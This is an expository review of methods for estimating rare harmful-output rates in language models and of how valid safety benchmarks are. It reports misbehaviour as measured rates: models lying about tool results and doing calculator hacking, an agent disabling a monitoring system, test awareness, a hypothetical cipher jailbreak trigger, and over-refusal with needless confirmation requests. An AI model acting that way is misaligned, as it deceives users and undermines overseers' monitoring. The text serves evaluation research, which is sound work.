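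The probability of a fixed sentence leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled 100 or 500 replies to each request and counted any that contained the key word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 requests had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, against 0.47 for assuming that the highest value in the test would stay the highest. Counting replies this way comes closer to what a developer wants to know, but it works only when the probabilities are fairly large, because a probability of one in 10,000 usually looks the same as zero in a hundred replies.

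The total risk also depends on more than the single riskiest request. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in a million chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 10 percent. Using 1,000 requests, Jones and colleagues also forecast this aggregate risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The developer in the running example could apply the method to its 520 clean requests. Extrapolating from those to the 100,000 harmful requests that arrive each day means scaling up by a factor of about 200, which is within the tested range. Extrapolating to a year of requests means a factor of 70,000. The longest extrapolation in the experiments was a factor of about 1,000, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight beyond that.

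### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Angell and colleagues offer a cheaper way to estimate the probability of any harmful reply to one particular request. They make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activations so that it refuses less. The copy gives harmful replies often enough to study. They then correct for the fact that these came from the copy, by weighting each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy:

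estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of replies sampled, p and q are each reply's probabilities under the original and the copy, and h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. If half of the copy's replies are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimate is unbiased, meaning the average over many repetitions would be right, but a single run can be badly wrong. If the copy hardly ever produces some kind of harmful reply that the original does produce, most runs will give an estimate that is too low. The tester can't tell from the result that this has happened, and the result gives no upper bound on the failure rate.

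The estimates mostly agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and about 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The direct check used 10,000 replies per request, so it cannot confirm probabilities much smaller than that. For Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply to one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, was 5 × 10⁻¹². That estimate may be right, but confirming it by direct sampling would take too many replies to be feasible.

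The more useful finding is that the probability of a harmful reply can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to trick anyone. One rewrite of the request about gender raised Phi-4's estimated probability to 0.15 percent. Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. With 100 replies per request, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful reply to 5 percent of the original requests, and to 31 percent when the researchers used the riskiest rewrite of each. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to the risk when someone words the request differently.

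They also split the rewrites at random into a test set and a deployment set, then used the test set to predict the worst case in the unseen deployment set, with good results. Nearly every original request had rewrites in both sets, so the experiment tested new wordings of familiar requests, not new subjects.

### A lower bound that always holds

A bound, unlike an estimate, is meant to fall on a known side of the true value. The 0.57 percent upper bound from the 520 requests that produced no failures is above the true failure rate with 95 percent confidence. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound that needs no confidence level.

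All possible replies to one request form a tree that branches at each token. A search program uses the model's internal activations to follow the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. Whenever a partial reply becomes harmful, the program adds its exact probability to a running total and stops following that branch. The total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, because it includes only harmful replies and counts each one once. If the search misses harmful replies, the bound is still valid but less useful.

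The search gave a lower bound of 1.3 in a million on the probability that Llama 3.2 3B, at a temperature of 0.4, gives a harmful reply when asked about the best ways to rob a bank. This refutes a claim that the request gets a harmful reply less than once in a million tries. A developer needs an upper bound to support a safety claim, though, and the search does not supply one. Ordinary sampling with the same number of generated tokens gave an upper bound of 10 percent. The true probability could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of about 75,000. Closing the gap by lowering the upper bound would require finding harmless replies that together account for almost all of the probability, and there are far too many to find.

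The guarantee also depends on what the program counts as harmful. Several experiments used short word lists to identify harmful replies. In one, any reply that named one of three network tools counted as harmful, even if it also warned that hacking is illegal, so the bound was proven only for replies that name those tools.

### Searching for rare inputs

The previous two methods start from a request that somebody has already chosen. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead search for rare inputs, using only the model's replies. They generate prompts by converting random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from a small language model's vocabulary. The failures they study are replies that run to at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves endlessly.

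One method starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 that got the longest replies. It makes small changes to those prompts to produce a new set whose replies are all at least as long as the shortest of those 100, then repeats the process. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. Each cut kept a tenth of the prompts, and 33.5 percent of the final set got replies longer than 20,000 tokens, which counted as failures. The estimated failure rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary testing with the same number would have found about one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

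This works because length comes in degrees, so progress can be measured during the search. The estimates also depend heavily on where the prompts come from. Taking them from a different small model changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their figures are for comparing models under fixed conditions, not for estimating how often the failures happen in deployment.

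| Work | What the tester samples | What the result is | Reported cost | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Requests from one source, with an elicitation probability for each | Estimate of the worst case among many more requests | 100 to 1,000 requests, each needing one run for a fixed sentence or 100 to 500 replies for any wording | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 and 3.5 Haiku, two base models |
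| Angell and colleagues | Replies to one request, from an unsafe copy | Unbiased estimate with no bound | About 500 replies for a probability near one in 10,000, plus access to the model's weights | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Olmo 3 7B, Phi-4 |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Replies to one request, by guided search | Lower bound, certain for the chosen definition of harm | About an hour per experiment on one H100 chip | Phi-4, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B |
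| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | Estimate for that source of prompts only | 200 to 3,700 prompts | Ten open models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

### A trigger missing from the sample

Suppose the chat assistant always complies with harmful requests written in a certain cipher, and one harmful request in 100,000 uses it. A random sample of 520 has about a 0.5 percent chance of including such a request, but the chance that at least one arrives on a given day is 63 percent. Even if the developer calculated the elicitation probability of all 520 requests perfectly, and the ten highest lay exactly on a straight line, extending that line might give a worst case of 0.1 percent for a day when the true figure is 100 percent.

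*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. The tail must stay straight out to the deployment volume, and the sample must contain the kinds of input that will score highest in deployment. The cipher breaks the second assumption even though the 520 requests are a fair random sample of what the assistant will receive, because a fair sample can easily be too small to include a rare kind of input. The original experiments did little to test this assumption, since all the requests about a given substance came from one model following one set of instructions.

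There is evidence that the forecasts also fail on real requests. Schwarzer and Niekum used real user messages that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated only eightfold, from 250 messages to 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Either a bend in the tail or a kind of message missing from the sample could cause such an error, and the example does not show which was responsible.

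No formula can estimate the score on the cipher from scores on ordinary requests if those scores contain no information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the formula, by training the model until forecasts from small samples match the results on larger sets. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the larger sets used in training have to include the rare inputs, so somebody must already have collected examples.

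The other methods are no better at finding the cipher. Angell and colleagues or Nazeri and colleagues could easily measure the danger if they were given a request written in it, but nothing in their methods would lead a tester to try one. The search that Eshra and colleagues use could find the cipher only if their source of prompts could produce it and replies got gradually worse as prompts came closer to it. The search is guided by that gradual change, so it cannot work towards a trigger that is either present or absent.

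The plain upper bound of 0.57 percent, by contrast, still holds because the cipher adds only 0.001 percent to the average failure rate, far less than the bound allows.

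## Whether the tested inputs resemble actual use

The 0.57 percent bound applies only if users' requests come in roughly the same mix as the 520 in the test. If the developer took all 520 from AdvBench, there is little reason to expect a similar mix in actual use. Researchers assembled AdvBench to test whether models would refuse, and people who use a chat assistant to get something done write differently.

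A test set is *representative* of deployment if the kinds of input that affect the failure rate appear in it in the same proportions as in use. *Coverage* is how many of those kinds appear at all, and *difficulty* is how often the inputs make a model fail. A set with one example of each of 500 kinds of harmful request has excellent coverage, but it isn't representative if most harmful requests from users are of only five kinds. A random sample of real requests is representative, apart from sampling error, but can still miss a cipher that appears in one request in 100,000.

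Sets of difficult prompts find faults quickly but are a poor guide to how often those faults occur in ordinary use. OpenAI keeps a set called Challenging Prompts, drawn from real conversations in which its earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compare GPT-5.4's results on that set with its record after release. In the test, 16.9 percent of its replies to prompts about graphic violence broke the rules, while none of its replies to prompts about non-violent crime did. In ordinary use the two rates were similar, at 13.7 and 11.4 per 100,000 replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

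Choosing inputs this way also distorts comparisons between old and new models. If a tester collects prompts that broke the old model, a new model that fails on different prompts will look safer even if it is no safer overall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this effect in one jailbreak test, calling the lower refusal rates of two earlier models "expected" because the attacks were designed to break earlier models.

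### How the mix of inputs changes the rate

Suppose two chat assistants each receive ordinary conversations and attacks. Assistant A fails in 0.02 percent of ordinary conversations and 5 percent of attacks. Assistant B fails in 0.05 percent of ordinary conversations and 2 percent of attacks. If w is the share of conversations that are attacks, the overall failure rate is

overall rate = w × (rate on attacks) + (1 − w) × (rate on ordinary conversations)

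| Share of attacks | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent, as in a test with equal numbers of each | 2.51 percent | 1.03 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.070 percent | 0.070 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.025 percent | 0.052 percent |

Each assistant behaves the same way in every row. On the test, B looks more than twice as safe as A. But if one conversation in a thousand is an attack, B fails twice as often as A. At ten million conversations a day, that means about 5,200 failures for B and 2,500 for A.

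A tester who knows what share of real inputs are attacks can measure the rates for attacks and for other inputs separately, then weight each by its share of actual use. This method, called reweighting, works if the tests cover every kind of input that matters and the examples of each kind are typical of it. Attacks chosen because they broke an older model, for example, are not typical of attacks in general.

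It also requires testing many ordinary conversations. With one attack per thousand conversations, 80 percent of A's failures happen in ordinary conversations, where A fails once in 5,000. A test with 500 ordinary conversations would most likely find no failures in them, which gives an upper bound of 0.6 percent, thirty times the true rate. Adding more attacks to the test would not lower this bound.

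### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A company that already has a model in use can learn the mix of inputs from its records of what people typed. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published a forecasting method called deployment simulation that uses these records. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. The share of those replies that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release.

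Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each new reply using a fixed prompt for each of 20 categories. Eleven categories are disallowed content, such as harassment or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misstating what a tool returned. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast. A grader that is too strict or too lenient will be so both times, so the comparison is still a fair test of the forecast. Neither the forecast nor the later results include harm that the graders never recognise.

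The new model writes only one reply, and its predecessor wrote the earlier replies in the conversation. Users might respond differently to the new model as a conversation goes on, and this method would not detect that. Simulating several turns in preliminary experiments brought no meaningful improvement.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so they made the final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the events but without knowing the results.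 After looking at the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes in the baselines used for comparison.

### How good the forecasts were

The most favourable result is that the simulation gave the right direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The Challenging Prompts gave the right direction in 7.

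Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts were ties in the extremism category. No model ever failed on those prompts, so they could not show a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts the team made blind. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right eight times and the Challenging Prompts nine.

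Forecast and observed rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of model and category. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times more common than others, whichever model is in use. Any forecast that separates the common ones from the rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's correlation with the outcomes is about 0.88, calculated from the rates that the paper lists. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 in each category gives about 0.87.

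The simulation was not more accurate than that assumption overall. The main registered hypothesis was that it would predict better than GPT-5.2's old rates, with each forecast scored by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If neither method were really better, the simulation would do at least this well about two times in three. The p-value was 0.64 for the forecasts registered before release and 0.20 for the revised ones, before the corrections raised it again.

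The simulation compared more favourably with Challenging Prompts, predicting rates more accurately in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). To convert results on the prompts into predicted rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category relating earlier models' results to their rates in use. They caution against treating the comparison as confirmation of the hypothesis, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. For the forecasts made before release, the p-value was 0.13.

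These are some of the individual forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
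| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was off by only 4 percent, even though the rate tripled between the two models. The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast a large fall, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

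Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Forecasts that are too low are worse than forecasts that are too high for a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

The paper's defence of the method is that it does better where rates change a lot. It predicted rates better than GPT-5.2's old rates did in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. This is true, but the split favours the simulation, because a baseline that predicts no change will do badly on categories selected because they changed. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be. A better, practical argument is that a developer who assumes no change can never get a warning, whereas the simulation did warn that lying about tools was about to triple.

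### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can fail because the simulated conditions differ from the real product, or because users start sending different inputs. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own post-release conversations. Any gap between the rewritten and real replies must come from the simulated conditions or chance, since the model and inputs are the same. The gap between GPT-5.4's replies in its own conversations and its replies in GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of the changed inputs.

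The largest errors came mostly from the simulated conditions. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT's users get, which they say they have since fixed. By the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI reported a typical gap of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 rewrote replies in its own conversations.

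That figure measures the quality of the simulation, not the accuracy of a forecast. The same system card says that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much. The checked forecasts are therefore the ones in the paper, and of those only the GPT-5.4 set was blind. A developer can run the check on the old model before releasing the new one, but the new model may misbehave in a way that depends on a detail the old model never exposed.

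Changed inputs mattered less over these few months, but in most categories a single model's rate varied more from week to week than rates differed between models. Some of this variation may be due to OpenAI changing the system prompt during a deployment. A rate measured in one fortnight may not hold in the next, and the researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

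The sample is also limited to ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and to versions of the models that reason before they answer. It excludes Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everyone who reaches the models through other companies' software. People who plan to ask for something harmful may well prefer a Temporary Chat. The rates there could be higher or lower, and the study's data can't show which.

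Rare failures also go undetected. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the detection limit at about one in 200,000 messages. If an assistant has ten million conversations a day, a failure in one in 200,000 of them would still happen 50 times a day. The paper suggests oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, which is again reweighting. That would not help with failures that depend on a new model's added capabilities, because nobody has yet had conversations that use them.

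### Agents and their tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model is an agent. An agent's next step depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation, and one task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Giving the new model access to the real systems is a poor solution because it might delete something or leak a password, and the test is meant to reveal such behaviour before deployment.

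Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses instead. They gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A separate model then tried to pick the real record from pairs of one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated record 11.6 percent of the time when the simulating model had none of the extra resources, and 49.5 percent of the time, close to guessing, when it had all of them.

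This is good evidence that the simulations look real, at least to GPT-5.4, which both simulated the tools and tried to tell the simulations from real use. The researchers also checked whether the simulations produce the right failure rates, which looking real does not guarantee. They had GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks, and it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones, which OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars". The sample included only tasks for which the team had a complete copy of the code.

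OpenAI used the method again before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. The simulations were somewhat easier to spot this time, passing as real in 42.6 percent of pairs, and Astra's reasoning showed more signs that it suspected a test. OpenAI presents the result as a signal about use inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for outside users.

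Comparing two simulations is more reliable than comparing a simulation with reality. If the made-up tools cause both models to misbehave 30 percent less, the ratio of 34 to 73 is still right, although both counts are too low. The ratio is wrong if the tools affect one model more than the other. A claim that Astra misbehaves about half as often as its predecessor on tasks like these therefore has better support than a claim that it misbehaves in 0.063 percent of them.

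### Public conversations and outside auditors

Only the developer has the private conversations that this method needs. An outside auditor could use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts missed the real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

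*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95 percent of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. One result in favour of realistic inputs is that the replays produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though the conversations predate that behaviour.

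Errors with WildChat were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tool use than in the others. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. An auditor would learn little from these conversations about how a coding agent behaves.

Outside auditors also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to judge dishonesty. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it from the graders raised the average error on the dishonesty categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a guess as a fact. This makes sense, because a confident wrong answer looks the same from outside whether or not the model had doubts.

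Sheahan and Carroll also compared companies. They replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages elaborate scenarios to draw out serious misbehaviour. For those models, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This could mean that ordinary chats predict serious misbehaviour, or that Petri's overall scores largely reflect common faults such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll suggest the second explanation but are not sure which is right. As an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 may also favour OpenAI's models when judging.

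An auditor can now say something about how well WildChat works for ChatGPT only because OpenAI checked it against private records. Nobody has published such a check for other companies' products. The graders and settings in OpenAI's test also matched its real product closely, which an auditor who reaches a model from outside might not manage. Without a similar check for the product in question, an auditor can only hope that "within a factor of three" holds there too. Other developers could run the check on their own records without releasing any conversations.

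### When someone selects the inputs

A random sample of inputs can also mislead when the people or programs using a model pick out its extreme outputs. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies this problem in experimental design, without language models. A chemist looking for a material that absorbs carbon dioxide may have millions of candidates but be able to test only a few. So the chemist trains a model that takes little compute to run, called a surrogate, to predict how well each candidate absorbs the gas, and picks the one with the highest prediction.

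The obvious audit of a surrogate, which counts how many random candidates it overrates by more than some tolerance, may not show how often it overrates the candidates it is used to select. Ma and Zhao tested two surrogates built with the same recipe, for a task where they knew every true answer. One overrated 24.7 percent of random candidates and the other 25.2 percent. But when they repeatedly used each surrogate to select the best of 1,000 candidates, the selected candidate was always overrated for one surrogate and never for the other.

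The audit could not distinguish them because it measured the number of errors and not their location. Choosing the candidate with the highest prediction tends to select any whose prediction is much too high. If a surrogate badly overrates 1 percent of candidates and ranks them above all the others, its top choice from a random pool of 100 will be a bad one 63 percent of the time.

The proposed remedy is to audit the whole procedure. The auditor draws a pool of candidates, uses the surrogate to choose one, and runs the real experiment on it. By the rule of three, about 300 such rounds without a bad choice show that fewer than 1 percent of choices will be bad. To get the same assurance for pools of 100 by testing random candidates, the auditor would have to show that the surrogate overrates fewer than one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 checks without finding an overrated candidate. Testing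 random candidates would also reject some surrogates that are safe in use, because their errors are on candidates the search never reaches.

An audit of this kind ranked 432 surrogates by the quality of their choices far better than the usual accuracy measure did. Its rank correlation with that quality was between 0.89 and 0.99, while the accuracy measure's was as low as 0.33. Ma and Zhao admit that part of this correlation is built in, since an audit with enough rounds comes close to measuring that quality directly. With a more realistic 120 rounds, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.94. Ma and Zhao also treat every result as out of date once someone retrains the surrogate or the candidates change, so the audit must be repeated.

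Testing a random sample of requests can understate how often a chat assistant will fail once people search for requests that work. Suppose 1 percent of the ways to word a harmful request get past the assistant. A random sample of wordings would correctly show a 1 percent failure rate. But someone who tries 100 wordings has a 63 percent chance of finding one that works, and if they post it online, everyone who copies it will succeed far more than 1 percent of the time. To predict this, a tester would have to sample whole attempts, including the retries and copying, rather than single requests. Replayed conversations contain some of this behaviour, but the attackers in them were working on the old model and will adapt to the new one.

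### Forecasts that need no explanation

GPT-5.4 was forecast to lie about its tools roughly 200 times in 100,000 replies, and making that forecast did not require knowing why it lies. The forecast came from a simulation that runs the actual model on conversations much like the ones it is about to have, so the method is closer to an opinion poll than to a theory of the model. For claims about rates, this is a counterexample to the idea that prediction requires an explanation of the model's behaviour.

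It is a counterexample only within fairly exact limits. The claim is about how often a particular set of graders will flag a GPT-5 reasoning model's replies to ChatGPT users who share their data, in the second and third weeks after release. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of what would happen after a sudden change in what models can do. The results also don't support a claim that a behaviour is absent or that the model is honest. The forecast succeeded even though GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in roughly one reply in 500.

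Even within those limits, the method gives no sign of which forecast will be badly wrong. Before the outcomes came in, the forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking looked as reliable as the forecast of 198 for lying about tools. A developer can still report past errors alongside each new forecast. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 15 were within a factor of two of the outcome and 19 were within a factor of four. Readers should then take a forecast of 10 per 100,000 to mean "probably between 5 and 20, possibly 40, and occasionally 200". Even these margins rest on one blind test of one model, and all 20 forecasts came from the same simulation, so they could easily have gone wrong together.

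## Whether a score measures the property named in the claim

Suppose the 520 test requests were a fair sample of the harmful requests that users send, and the assistant refused all of them every time the developer ran the test. The developer then writes in its system card that the assistant is harmless. That could still be false, because the test measured only refusals, and an assistant can harm people in ways other than complying with harmful requests.

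The claim lacks construct validity, the match between a score and the property it is named for. Psychologists developed the idea for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. It differs from reliability, the degree to which repeating a test gives the same result, and from the representativeness of the test inputs. A bathroom scale could give the same reading every time, and be used on a representative sample of the population, without measuring anyone's height. Its readings would even correlate loosely with height, because tall people tend to weigh more.

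Researchers differ on how strictly to define validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat it as a matter of degree that depends on how much evidence a score provides for a claim about the property. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, adopt a stricter definition from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Under that definition, a test is valid only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. A refusal benchmark would then measure "the tendency to refuse harmful requests" only if models have a single such tendency, which is doubtful.

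### What "harmless" adds to refusal

An assistant with tools can do harm without writing anything objectionable. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) put 384 harmful requests to five open models, first as plain chat and then with tools for tasks such as wire transfers. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as one requesting protected patient data. Qwen3 14B refused 75 percent of the requests in chat, but with tools it made an unsafe call on 52 percent of those it had refused. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, 10 percent, but it seldom called a tool, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe.

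Part of the gap may come from wording, because only the tool versions of the requests named specific tools. The five models are also well behind the current frontier. Even so, developers can't assume that an assistant that refuses a request in chat will also refuse to carry it out with tools.

Refusing can also be harmful. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which studies how models respond to suicidal users, points out that people who mention self-harm are typically expressing distress, not asking for help with a method. Suicide-prevention practice emphasises staying in contact with them, and a refusal can end that contact.

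### Whether the test items and the judge fit the claim

The simplest evidence for validity comes from reading the test items, which psychologists call checking content validity. Chouldechova and colleagues did this for a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, each meant to break a rule in the usage policies of large AI companies. Models had answered 31 to 52 percent of them without a jailbreak. One prompt asked how the paid subscription model of adult websites works, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. Of the ten prompts about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The study that introduced the prompts had reported attack success rates above 80 percent in that category as evidence that OpenAI's ban was failing.

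The judge can also make equally safe systems look different. If α is the true rate of harmful replies, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake, the expected score is

expected attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful replies 50 percent of the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of each system's replies. If the judge flags 76 percent of harmful and 16 percent of harmless replies from the first system, but 90 and 30 percent from the second, their expected scores are 46 and 60 percent. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. One study found a similar problem in practice, where its judges often misread a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

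A score can also depend on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which a new jailbreak succeeded 89 percent of the time and an older one 31 percent. The new method got 392 replies to each request, while the old method got one. Repetition alone can produce a high score. When Chouldechova's team sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, 83 percent succeeded at least once.

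### Whether refusal benchmarks agree with one another

If several benchmarks measure the same property, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly well. For refusal and bias, the correlations were often near zero or negative.

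Among benchmarks for refusal, reasoning and comprehension, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared label did. For instance, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal benchmarks with free-form replies. Desai and colleagues do not conclude from this that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since "refusal" may cover several properties that need not occur together.

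Stewart and colleagues found evidence that HarmBench measures more than one refusal ability. They fitted statistical models to most of the results from 81 AI models on 398 HarmBench items, then used them to predict the rest. Some of the statistical models gave each AI model a single refusal ability, while others gave it separate abilities to refuse direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The best single-ability model had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for the three-ability model. A developer could therefore raise an AI model's HarmBench score by training it to refuse more requests for copyrighted text, even if it refused no more requests about chemical weapons.

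These results apply to the models in one public leaderboard. Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. On three other refusal datasets in the same leaderboard, the average pass rate was between 92 and 94 percent, so those datasets could hardly distinguish the models.

### Separating safety from capability

A safety score may rise only because models have become better at understanding questions. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with the amount of compute used in training. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

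Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, may partly reflect how well a model reasons. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that we can't tell from the text. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy had a stronger average correlation with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15. They also note that BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

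Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a better refusal score may reflect more caution about everything. There is some evidence that safety scores can measure more than capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between scores on AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks, and resistance to jailbreaks, after controlling for two tests of knowledge. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and the two measures partly overlap in content. The same paper reports that on R-Judge, another agent-safety benchmark, answering "unsafe" every time scored higher than five of the systems tested.

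A safety score that correlates with capability can still be useful. For example, an assistant that knows which drugs interact will probably harm fewer patients than one that doesn't. But a developer who credits a higher safety score to safety training needs evidence that an equally capable model without that training would have scored worse.

### Whether the score predicts anything outside the test

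For claims about deployment, the most relevant evidence is whether models with better scores do less harm in use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) finds that people rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes they are supposed to represent. OpenAI made one of the few such checks when it compared its Challenging Prompts with later ChatGPT records, and the prompts predicted those records poorly.

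The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Those scores would not have helped anyone choose the more reliable model.

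### How often benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often benchmark makers address these problems. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then recorded what each paper claimed its benchmark measured, how the benchmark measured it and what evidence the paper gave.

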